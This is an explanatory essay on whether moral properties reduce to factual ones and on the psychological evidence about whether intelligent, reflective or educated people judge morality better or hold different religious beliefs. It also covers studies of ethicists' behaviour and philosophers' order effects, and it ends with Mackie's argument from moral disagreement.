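Philosophers on nearly every side accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ factually. They call this the supervenience of the moral on the factual. If the doctor may help this woman to die, she may also help another woman whose case is factually identical. Martin can accept this principle, since he thinks both acts would be wrong.

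In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argues from supervenience that moral properties are descriptive ones:

1. Take every right act that there could possibly be, and describe each one completely in factual terms, including its circumstances.
2. Join all these descriptions with "or" to make one enormous description.
3. Every right act fits this description, and any act that fits it is right, because it is factually just like some right act.
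4. So being right and fitting the description go together in every possible case.
5. Properties that go together in every possible case are the same property.
6. So being right is the same property as fitting the description.

Critics usually attack the fifth step. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, but having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles. Jackson says they are one property described in two ways. It is hard to know who is right, because philosophers have no agreed way of counting properties.

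Even if Jackson's argument succeeds, we would have to know which acts are right before we could write the enormous description. Ruth would include the doctor's act and Martin would leave it out, and supervenience gives neither of them a reason to change. Supervenience doesn't close Hume's gap either. Pigden accepts for the sake of argument that the facts about an act might make it necessarily wrong, but he replies that "If the facts are like this, the act is wrong" would still not be a truth of logic.

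Jackson holds that moral words get their meaning from the whole network of people's moral opinions, as it would be after they had criticised and improved it for long enough. On this view, someone who knew all the facts and understood the mature network could work out which property "right" names. But people have not finished improving the network, and Jackson admits that different groups might end up with different ones. If they did, "right" might name different properties for different groups.

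There may be moral facts even if no "ought" can be logically deduced from an "is", and if a moral property is identical with a natural one, someone could know the natural facts without noticing the identity. Nobody can deduce that Mark Twain lived in Hartford from "Samuel Clemens lived in Hartford" alone, but that is no reason to doubt that Twain existed. A neighbour could also have known everything Clemens did at home without realising that he was Twain. The neighbour could have found out by writing to Twain's publisher, but people who disagree about which natural property goodness is have not found an authority they would all accept.

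## Evidence on whether abler and better-informed people judge morality better

Psychologists can test whether intelligent people are better at arithmetic by marking their answers, but they have no answer key for moral questions such as whether euthanasia is wrong. They can find out which moral claims people endorse, how consistent they are and how they behave, but not who is right. Even if every intelligent person agreed on a moral claim, their agreement would support it only if we already had reason to trust intelligent people's moral judgment.

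Experiments can show that people's moral judgments are unreliable when those judgments are inconsistent, although they cannot show that consistent people are right. Suppose a man hears the same facts about a doctor and a dying woman twice, in a different order each time, and reaches opposite verdicts about the doctor. If there is a correct answer, he was wrong at least once.

### Intelligence and moral values

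Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, compared people's scores on reasoning tests with how strongly they endorsed six values: care, equality, proportionality (roughly, that people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. People who scored higher endorsed all six less strongly, including care and equality, which many educated people would probably expect intelligence to strengthen. According to Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, 463 people in the first study and 857 in the second completed both parts.

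The association was modest. On a scale from 0 (no link) to −1 (a perfect inverse link), it was −0.19 and −0.18 in the two studies for care and equality, and −0.24 and −0.25 for the other four values. Zakharin and Bates think analytic thinking may weaken people's intuitive moral reactions, but they cannot tell whether intelligence causes the difference. Another possibility is that people who quickly think of exceptions avoid agreeing strongly with sweeping statements about loyalty or compassion, but care no less about their friends or about people in pain.

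Other findings are closer to what educated people expect. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, describes a study of more than 15,000 Australians in which more intelligent people were more likely to endorse benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, and less likely to value tradition, security and conformity. This need not contradict the British result, since someone can feel less strongly than others about every value and still be surer than they are that kindness matters more than tradition. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* (2012), Gordon Hodson and Michael Busseri used two British surveys that followed people from childhood. Children with lower test scores expressed more racial prejudice as adults, largely because they had become more socially conservative.

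We rely on our own moral judgement when we count less prejudice as an improvement, though most of us would agree with that judgement and there are good arguments for it. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from reasoning. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that the link between childhood intelligence and socially progressive attitudes depends heavily on whether people go to college. Students may meet better arguments there, or they may pick up the opinions of the people they live with.

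### Answers to trolley problems

De Lazari-Radek and Singer hope that careful reasoning leads people towards impartial concern for everyone's good. A theory from the psychologist Joshua Greene seems to support this hope. He thinks that when people consider killing one person to save five, a quick emotional reaction turns them against it, while slower reasoning inclines them to accept it. Psychologists call accepting it the consequentialist or utilitarian answer, because it is based on the result. If Greene is right, one might expect intelligent people to give this answer more often.

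Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2020), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, looked for a link between intelligence and consequentialist moral judgement in three studies with 675 people altogether. In the first two, Belgian students had twelve minutes to work on 45 logic problems. In the third, Americans recruited online took a ten-word vocabulary test. Everyone also judged a series of dilemmas, such as whether to torture someone to stop a bomb from going off. The correlation across the three studies was −0.02, which is practically zero. By the researchers' calculation, the results made no association about seven times more credible than the positive one they had expected.

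University students differ less in ability than the general public, which makes an association harder to detect, and a ten-word test measures intelligence only crudely. Bostyn and colleagues warn that real decisions may demand more thought than imaginary ones with guaranteed outcomes. Still, their result is evidence against clever people having a strong tendency to accept such sacrifices. The researchers suggest that willingness to think matters more than ability, and that people who take longer may simply give their first emotional reaction time to fade.

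Experiments that change how much people think have produced at most small effects on their moral judgements. *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 731 results from 139 studies, found that intuitive thinking favoured rule-following judgements, with an odds ratio of 1.18. If half the people who reflected followed the rule against killing, about 54 per cent of those relying on intuition would do so. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 results from about 14,000 participants and found an effect in the same direction, but too small to distinguish from chance. But in the experiments reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules.

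Even when reflective people accept the sacrifice, they may not be reasoning as utilitarians. A utilitarian would consider the sacrifice required, not just permissible. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, point to earlier studies in which people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible, but no more likely to call it required. The test uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

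Gouiran and Cova suspected that reflective people are just more lenient. They asked 455 Americans to judge minor wrongs, such as that of Jennifer, who leaves her dog's mess in the park because she can't be bothered to walk back for a bag. Those who did better on two reasoning tests judged people like Jennifer a little less harshly, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.15. They were also less inclined to condemn somebody who buys a house instead of giving the money to charity. This is good evidence against the utilitarian explanation, since a utilitarian would be harsher than most people about the house.

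Leniency was supposed to explain a link between reflection and answers to the trolley problems, but the same participants showed no such link. In a further study of 428 people, those who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no more lenient than others, although those who did well on other measures of reflection were. So leniency probably explains the link only in part, if at all. We also don't know whether leniency is a merit. Reflective people may have a better sense of proportion about dog mess, or they may notice wrongdoing less.

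### Tests of moral reasoning

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg tried to measure how people reason about morality, whatever they conclude. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. A child may say Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. An older person may appeal to what a good husband would do, or to the need for laws, and a few people appeal to principles they think any society should respect. Kohlberg arranged these kinds of reasons in stages. The Defining Issues Test, which draws on his stages, asks people which considerations matter most in a dilemma.

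Intelligent people have some advantage on tests of moral reasoning. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, describes studies in which academically able pupils tended to score higher on the Defining Issues Test, and gifted ones reached the later stages earlier than their peers. However, ability did not predict scores consistently. In one German study of 129 children aged six to eight, intelligence was unrelated to how they explained what was wrong with stealing sweets or picking on someone.

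The review criticizes much of this research. Researchers often took "gifted" to mean "intelligent" without saying how schools had chosen the gifted pupils. Some samples were small or came from a few selective schools. The psychologist Wiggam claimed in 1941 that people become more moral as they become more intelligent. He reported that brighter children were less likely to lie, cheat or steal, but gave no evidence that his tests of character were reliable.

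Even with better studies, another problem would remain. Kohlberg's order of stages comes partly from Kant, so someone who thinks ethics is mainly about loyalty or obedience to God will deny that the last stage is the best. The stages also classify reasons instead of verdicts, so Ruth and Martin could both get the highest score, because her appeal to the patient's freedom and his to the value of life are the same kind of reason.

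The review also mentions people who suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were sixteen months old. They had normal intelligence and language but never acquired ordinary moral rules. They stole and did not respond to punishment. Such people are very rare, but they show that someone can reason normally about most things and still fail to learn morality.

### Moral philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers' practice at moral reasoning makes them better judges. They asked more than 300 philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, to judge pairs of similar cases in different orders. In one pair, one bystander diverts a trolley onto a person and another pushes a man in front of it. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The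 order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming him as a side effect. Martin's principle about intending death is related. A philosopher might accept or reject such a principle partly because of which example she read first.

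In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection makes philosophers less sensitive to the order in which cases are presented. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. The order still affected judgments, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach moral truth by testing principles against cases. It does not show that philosophers are unreliable about everything, since presumably no order would make many of them approve of torturing children for fun.

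In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the behaviour of ethicists with that of other philosophers and professors in other subjects, with about 200 people in each group. They asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists behaved no better overall. Sixty per cent of them said that regularly eating mammal meat was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

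Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on nearly every question. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists there disapproved of more strongly and reported doing less.

These comparisons don't show how studying ethics affects a person's behavior. Perhaps people who worry about their own conduct are more likely to become ethicists, and would have behaved worse without their training. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided this problem in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) by assigning 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a video, and discussed their topic for fifty minutes.

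The researchers then looked at 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in each group included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. Students who had studied meat were also more likely to agree that eating meat from factory farms is unethical (43 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of the others).

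This experiment is the best evidence here that moral teaching can change what people do. A fall of seven points after one short class is not trivial. But the experiment doesn't show whether the students changed because the argument persuaded them, the video upset them, or they wanted to please their teachers. It also doesn't show that they came closer to the truth, since a cattle farmer could accept every figure and still say that the class had misled the students.

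### Numeracy and partisan reasoning

Many moral disputes are partly about facts, and here at least researchers can mark the answers. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues did so in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
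| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 per cent of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. The cream can seem to work because 223 is the biggest number in the table. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that those who used the cream did worse.

Other participants saw the same figures, relabelled to show whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. The correct reading sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it. Numerate people were again better at finding the correct answer when it suited their politics. When it didn't, their skill helped them much less, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were bad with them.

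Kahan's explanation is that people look harder for a mistake when they dislike the obvious answer. A conservative who sees that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban has a reason to check the percentages, but he does not check them if the obvious answer pleases him. An able person has more to gain from checking, so his ability may help him defend what he already believes.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but did not find that numerate people did so more. When participants compared two readings of the data, the numerate ones were better at choosing the correct one, even if they disliked it. Kahan and Peters replied that they had found the original effect again in a new sample. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin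 and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American public.

We can therefore be fairly confident that politics affects how people read evidence, but not that cleverness makes this worse. Ballarini and Sloman's result suggests that it would help to show people the rival interpretation instead of waiting for them to look for it.

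### The argument from moral progress

Some moral realists think history gives better evidence than experiments, because experiments cover a few minutes or weeks of people's lives, while people have reasoned about morality for centuries and their views have changed a great deal. Michael Smith, who thinks fully rational people would want the same things, points out that people once disagreed about slavery as stubbornly as they now do about other matters, and that argument helped to end the dispute. He expects argument to settle many present disputes too, and thinks moral truths best explain why it succeeds.

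According to Hassan, Michael Huemer thinks opinion in nearly every country has moved in a liberal direction, towards treating people as equals, respecting individuals and using less violence. Examples include the end of legal slavery, votes for women, and growing disapproval of torture and conquest. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if all these changes had separate causes and still went in the same direction. He says slavery was abolished "because slavery was unjust." He thinks people gradually overcame their biases and saw moral truths by reason.

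In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker suggests how greater intelligence might have contributed to the decline in violence. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, with the largest gains on questions that require abstract reasoning. Pinker thinks this made it easier for people to set aside their own point of view and consider general principles. James Flynn, after whom the rise is named, told a story about his father, who was born in 1885 and prejudiced against black people. When his sons asked how he would feel if he woke up black, he said it was the stupidest thing they had ever said, since nobody had ever woken up black.

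The father's reply shows how a person can avoid an argument like Hare's about the debtors by refusing to take a hypothetical question seriously. But the ideally coherent Caligula shows that a person can imagine someone else's position without caring about it. The dates also fit the argument only loosely. Most countries abolished slavery before the rise in test scores that Flynn recorded, and Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world when it elected the Nazis. Pinker himself attributes much of the decline in violence to trade and stronger government.

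Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral opinions have converged but denies that this supports moral realism, because people can come to agree without good reasons. More and more people wear the same brands of trainers, but nobody takes this as evidence of a truth about which shoes to wear. A football team needs everyone to wear the same colour, whichever it is, and a society may similarly need shared rules more than it needs any particular ones. Rulers can also give people a financial reason to agree. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which encouraged them to convert, and the converts' descendants grew up sincerely believing in Islam.

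Huemer could say that causes like these explain agreement but not why so many societies moved in the same direction. Hassan answers with theories that moral rules spread because they suit human feelings or interests. Shaun Nichols argues that rules survive better if they fit our emotional reactions, and watching someone suffer upsets most people. Nietzsche thought that the weak invented the ideal of equality to protect themselves from the strong. If he was right, the ideal would keep spreading as people found new ways to use it for protection, even if nobody had perceived a moral truth.

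Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the argument from progress. That seems too strong, since an argument to the best explanation can survive rivals that are possible but worse. Nichols himself admits there are too many good stories about where moral rules came from, and too little historical evidence to choose between them. But Hassan is right that Smith and Huemer need to show from the historical record that arguments caused the changes, and that they did so because they were good arguments.

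Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill raise a more basic doubt in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay mainly about whether people will agree in future. We judge past values by our own, which come from that same history, so we would expect history to seem to have moved in the right direction. A medieval bishop could likewise have seen the conversion of Europe as moral progress.

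The liberal trend has three other possible explanations. It may have been an accident. Values might now be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had begun in China, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The trend may also depend on economic conditions, if liberal societies do better once industrialised. Or people may have conformed because unusual views make trade harder and conflict more likely. In 1890, for example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy under heavy pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

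They also doubt that moral progress has been as steady as people think. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. This may be because much past progress depended on mistreated people organising, striking and speaking for themselves, which farm animals can't do. If so, reason may produce less progress without pressure from the victims than Huemer supposes.

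The campaign against the British slave trade is one of the better cases for Huemer's view. Most of the campaigners in Parliament and the churches had never been slaves and had nothing to gain. Thomas Clarkson travelled thousands of miles to interview sailors, and in 1788 abolitionists published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly traders packed people into the hold. Formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano described being held there. This information seems to have changed many minds, but it could do so because readers already believed that it was wrong to treat people cruelly without a very good reason, and they learned that the trade did this. A non-cognitivist can explain their change of mind as easily as Huemer can. Outside Britain, the trade also ended partly by force, because the Royal Navy stopped the ships.

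## Evidence on intelligence, education and religious belief

Psychologists can study whether intelligent or educated people are more or less religious than others and try to explain why, but, as with morality, they have no way to check which religious beliefs are correct.

### The correlation with intelligence

In Western countries, more intelligent people are slightly less religious on average. The psychologists Miron Zuckerman, Jordan Silberman and Judith Hall combined 63 studies in *The relation between intelligence and religiosity* (2013). Among college students and the general population, the average correlation between intelligence and strength of religious belief was −0.24. In 2020, Zuckerman, Hall and two new colleagues repeated the analysis with 83 studies and found an average correlation between −0.20 and −0.23.

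Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that goes with variation in the other. Here that share is between 4 and 6 per cent, so about 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly people believe has no statistical connection with intelligence. If we picked two people at random and guessed that the more intelligent one was less religious, we would be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. This assumes a correlation of −0.20 and that both traits follow a bell curve.

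The 2020 analysis gives separate figures for three kinds of sample, after leaving out studies with weaker designs, such as those that used only school grades to measure intelligence:

| Sample | Studies | Average correlation with belief |
|---|---|---|
| Under college age | 11 | −0.07 |
| College students | 29 | −0.18 |
| Other adults | 22 | −0.20 |

College students vary less in intelligence than the general public, and correcting for this strengthens their negative correlation between intelligence and religiosity to −0.23. In studies that measured both belief and behaviour, intelligence had a correlation of −0.21 with religious belief but only −0.04 with behaviour such as going to church, which people may do for company or to please their families.

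Dürlinger and Pietschnig (2022), in *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, combined 89 studies of 201,457 people and found a weaker correlation of −0.14, which explains about 2 per cent of the variation. They included studies that measured religiosity by churchgoing or intelligence by school grades. They analysed the data in 192 different ways, and all 135 statistically significant results were negative. We can therefore be confident about the direction of the link, but its size depends on what researchers count as religion and intelligence.

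The link can also be very weak among people of the same religion. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2026) found correlations between intelligence and belief of −0.09 among Catholics and −0.06 among Protestants in American survey data. Perhaps intelligence has more to do with whether people leave a church than with how firmly its members believe.

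Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall offered three explanations for why more intelligent people tend to be less religious. Intelligent people may conform less, and so resist what religious authorities tell them. They may think more analytically and trust their first impressions less. Or they may need religion less, because intelligence already gives them some of what other people get from religion, such as self-control and a feeling of being in charge of their lives. If the third explanation is right, intelligent people are no better than others at finding out whether God exists. If the first is right, they have an advantage only where the authorities are wrong.

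### Experiments on analytic thinking

The analytic-thinking explanation has attracted the most research. Gervais and Norenzayan (2012), in *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, gave 179 Canadian students the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. Students who scored higher tended to be a little less religious, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.22 on three measures of belief.

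Gervais and Norenzayan then tried to make people think more analytically. In one experiment, 57 students looked at pictures of either Rodin's statue *The Thinker* or an ancient Greek statue of a discus thrower before rating their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average rating was 62 among those who saw the discus thrower and 41 among those who saw *The Thinker*. In other experiments, people unscrambled sentences containing words such as "reason" and "ponder", or answered questions in a font that was hard to read. Each time, they reported less belief than people in a comparison group.

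Twenty points is a surprisingly large effect for a few pictures of a statue. Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 941 people in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)* (2017), using the same pictures and instructions, which Gervais checked. People who saw *The Thinker* reported slightly stronger religious belief than the control group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The participants were evidently paying attention, since they showed the expected effect in an unrelated test about rolling dice.

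The original experiments may not have tested the effect of analytic thinking. Sanchez and colleagues cite larger studies in which the pictures and the unscrambled sentences had little or no effect on scores on the reflection test. Hard-to-read fonts made no meaningful difference to those scores among 7,367 people. If these methods do not make people more analytic, their failure to change belief does not show that analytic thinking has no effect on it. Other researchers replicated the result of the sentence-unscrambling experiment with Turkish students, so the evidence is mixed, but it is much weaker than it looked in 2012.

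Taking the reflection test might itself put people in a sceptical mood. Finley, Tang and Schmeichel (2015), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief*, found a clear correlation between reflection and religious belief only when people took the test before answering questions about religion. But Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, randomised the order for 7,771 students. Those who took the test first rated their belief about one point lower out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation between reflection and belief was −0.13, which means reflection accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in belief.

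### Differences between countries

Gervais, van Elk and colleagues (2018) tested Gervais's theory more widely in *Analytic atheism*, which studied 3,461 people in 13 countries. For each extra correct answer on the three-question reflection test, belief in God was less than 2 points lower on a 100-point scale. The link was clear only in Australia, Singapore and the United States. In Britain, reflective people were, if anything, slightly more religious. Gervais and colleagues conclude that where a stranger comes from may predict his religious belief better than how analytically he thinks.

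Surveys of whole populations support this advice. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in belief in God* (Aglozo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries. The share who believed in God, gods or spiritual forces was 20 per cent in Japan, 44 in Sweden, 54 in Britain, 73 in the United States and almost 100 in Egypt. Some of the gap between countries may come from how people understood the question in different languages. But with correlations as small as these, even a large difference in reasoning ability would explain very little of the gap.

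Gervais and colleagues found the link between reflection and unbelief mainly in more religious countries. They suggest that reflective people may question whatever most people around them believe. If so, reflective people might be more religious than average in a very secular country. However, Ghasemi and colleagues report that Michael Stagnaro and Gordon Pennycook found nearly the reverse among 20,216 people in 16 countries. The link was absent in Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, all very religious countries.

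Neither study made sure it was comparing similar people in each country, which may be why their results disagree. Ghasemi and colleagues compared only university students. They found the link everywhere except Hungary and Spain when they analysed the 19 countries together, but it was clear in only eight when they estimated each country separately. There is probably a weak link in most of these countries, but most of the samples were too small to confirm it.

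### Education

Education seems to affect some parts of religion more than others. According to Aglozo and colleagues, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote found that education weakens belief in miracles and the Devil but makes people more likely to attend services, perhaps because educated people join more social activities in general. In a 2017 report on the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 55 per cent of college graduates were certain that God exists, compared with 66 per cent of people who had not gone beyond high school. Christian graduates, though, were about as observant as Christians with less education.

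Such comparisons can hide an effect of education. The sociologist Philip Schwadel followed the same Americans over time and found that higher education made them somewhat less religious. He did not see this effect when he compared graduates with other people, because religious teenagers were more likely to go to college.

The economist Daniel Hungerman studied Canadian laws that made children stay at school longer. In a 2014 paper, he estimated that an extra year of school made people four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion as adults. Since the children had not chosen to stay, this is good evidence that schooling changed them, but it doesn't show how. They may have learned to reason better, learned facts that conflicted with their religion, or spent another year away from religious parents.

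Nearly all the studies of intelligence and religious belief come from countries where most religious people are Christians, and Zuckerman and his colleagues warn against applying the findings to Buddhism or Hinduism. Someone who doubts that a perfectly good God would allow so much suffering has no similar reason to doubt the Buddhist teaching that nothing lasts.

### Scientists

In 1914, the psychologist James Leuba asked American scientists whether they believed in a God who answers prayers. About 40 per cent did. Edward Larson and Larry Witham repeated his question in 1996 and got almost the same figure. But when they put it to members of the National Academy of Sciences, whom other members elect for their research, only 7 per cent believed in such a God. Mathematicians were the most likely to believe, at about 14 per cent, and biologists the least, at under 6 per cent.

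Leuba's question is narrow, since a person can believe in a creator who does not answer prayers. Even so, the fall from 40 per cent to 7 per cent is far larger than the weak correlation with intelligence would predict, so ability probably does not explain all of it. Religious students may be less attracted to a scientific career, or less welcome in some departments. In a survey of scientists at leading American universities, Elaine Howard Ecklund and Christopher Scheitle found in 2007 that upbringing was among the best predictors of whether a scientist was religious. Many of the unbelievers had grown up in homes where religion mattered little, so science was not the reason they did not believe.

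Ecklund and other colleagues later surveyed scientists in eight countries and regions. In the United States, scientists were much less likely than the public to call themselves religious. In Hong Kong, 39 per cent of scientists called themselves religious, compared with 20 per cent of the public. In Taiwan, the figures were 54 and 44 per cent. We would not expect the results in Hong Kong and Taiwan if scientific training generally destroyed religious belief.

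### Philosophers and philosophers of religion

Scientists are experts on nature, but few have studied the arguments about God in detail. Philosophers are more likely to have done so, and most are atheists. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19 per cent theism, compared with 73 and 15 per cent in the first survey, in 2009.

In 2009, about 72 per cent of philosophers who specialise in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, a much higher share than among other philosophers. The group was small, at 47 people, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

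One explanation is that philosophers of religion are experts who have read Aquinas, Swinburne and Plantinga more carefully than their colleagues have, and perhaps anyone who did so would find the case for God stronger than most atheists suppose. The other explanation is that believers are more likely to choose the subject. A Christian student has an obvious reason to spend her life on arguments about God, whereas an atheist may see little point in studying arguments about a god he doesn't believe in.

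If 15 per cent of philosophers are theists and studying the philosophy of religion changes nobody's mind, theists would have to be about fifteen times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it. That ratio is high but not absurd, since many atheists regard the subject as settled. Some atheists also leave the field. In 2010, Keith Parsons announced that he was giving it up because he could no longer take the case for theism seriously.

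The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had taken up the subject and whether their views had changed, and published her analysis as *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018). Many of the believers said they had turned to philosophy to understand or defend a faith they already held. Some respondents had since changed their minds, somewhat more often away from theism than towards it. This supports the selection explanation. If expertise produced the theists, we would expect more of them to have come to believe through their studies.

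People who answer such questions may misremember what motivated them, and those who had left the field were unlikely to take part. It would be better to ask students whether they believe in God before their first philosophy class and again after they have specialised. Selection also doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. A woman who became a doctor because she already believed in medicine may still know more about it than her critics.

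The same doubt applies to philosophers in general. Religious students who like abstract questions can study theology or become priests, so philosophy departments may have had fewer believers from the start. De Cruz and Johan De Smedt also found that theists rated arguments for God as stronger, while atheists rated arguments against God as stronger. Either the arguments had persuaded them, or they judged the arguments by conclusions they already held.

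### Telling the explanations apart

If intelligence is linked to unbelief because good reasoning undermines religion, reflective people should leave religions more often than they join them, wherever they live. Byrd, Stich and Sytsma (2025), in *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures*, found something like this in four studies of more than 70,000 people. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to have left their childhood religion, but no more likely to have converted to one. When the researchers excluded those who had left, they no longer found a link between reflection and unbelief.

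This is some of the best evidence that reflection leads people away from religion, though the effect is small. In Byrd and colleagues' largest study, reflection accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how religious people were. Converts were also rare, so a link between reflection and conversion would have been hard to detect. And 97 per cent of the participants lived in the United States, where leaving religion has become common. It would help to study people who grew up without religion in China and later became Christians. If they are more reflective than their unbelieving siblings, reflection probably makes people question their upbringing, whatever it was. The case that reasoning undermines religion would be stronger if they are less reflective. Byrd and colleagues mention experiments in which encouraging reflection made some non-believers more open to God, which fits the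 idea that people question whatever they started with.

Another possibility is that clever people tend to end up in universities and professions where few people believe in God, and adopt the views of those around them. This is almost the opposite of Zuckerman's suggestion that they conform less. It would explain why the link is so weak before college age, although that could also be because teenagers' beliefs are often unsettled. It fits less well with the 2020 analysis, in which allowing for people's education reduced the correlation only from −0.20 to −0.18. But most studies record how long people spent in education, not whether their friends and teachers believed in God. Researchers could learn more from colleges that assign roommates at random. If conformity is the cause, able students who live with believers should keep their faith more often than equally able students who live with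 atheists.

A believer may say instead that clever people resist a God they ought to recognise, perhaps because they are proud of their own judgement. If so, unbelievers should tend to be overconfident. Reflection tests give this idea little support, because people do well on them by doubting the first answer that comes to mind, which we would not expect proud people to do.

Plantinga and Evans could explain the same results better. If people can become aware of God without an argument, someone who habitually distrusts first impressions might lose this awareness, and reflective people would then believe less even if God existed. An atheist will say that reflective people have corrected a mistake, as they do when they realise the ball costs five cents. We can check the ball's price with arithmetic, but we can't know whether they have corrected a mistake about God without first knowing whether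 he exists.

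## What persistent disagreement shows and how a better answer could be recognised

When people can't look up an answer, they often rely on how much able people agree about it. Able people agree about the price of the ball but not about God or euthanasia. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie used disagreement about morality to argue that there are no moral facts.

### Mackie's argument

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie points out that moral codes differ between societies, periods, and classes in the same society. He grants that this alone proves nothing, because scientists disagree too. But he thinks scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas moral judgements differ because they "reflect adherence to and participation in different ways of life" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*).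 For example, he thinks people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Mackie finds this explanation more plausible than the idea that every society perceives the same objective values and most perceive them very badly.

As Tersman (2021) points out in *Moral Disagreement*, this explanation does not rule out moral facts. Monogamy might be best even if people approve of it only out of habit. So the argument shows at most that we don't need moral facts to explain why people disagree. To make disagreement count against moral facts, Mackie needs a further premise, such as David Wiggins's claim that people will come to agree on a truth in favourable circumstances. A realist could reject that premise by saying that we cannot know moral facts, but then greater intelligence would not let us know them either.

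Most realists reply that moral disagreement persists because circumstances have not favoured agreement. Many people who disagree about the death penalty also disagree about whether it deters murderers. People resist arguments against things they enjoy or profit from, which distorts ethics more than astronomy. Some disagreements may be only apparent, since two societies might accept the same deeper principle but differ over polygamy because it works well in one and badly in the other. Derek Parfit added in 1984 that people had not been doing ethics without religious assumptions for long, so it was too early to give up hope of agreement.

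These replies probably explain a good deal of moral disagreement. The disputes that matter are the ones Tersman calls radical, which would remain even among informed, consistent and impartial people.

### Disputes that might remain

Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona to look for a moral disagreement that did not come from different factual beliefs. He reported in 1954 that they were less troubled than white Americans when children played roughly with captured birds, although they did not think that birds felt less pain. Critics doubt that he could rule out every relevant difference in belief.

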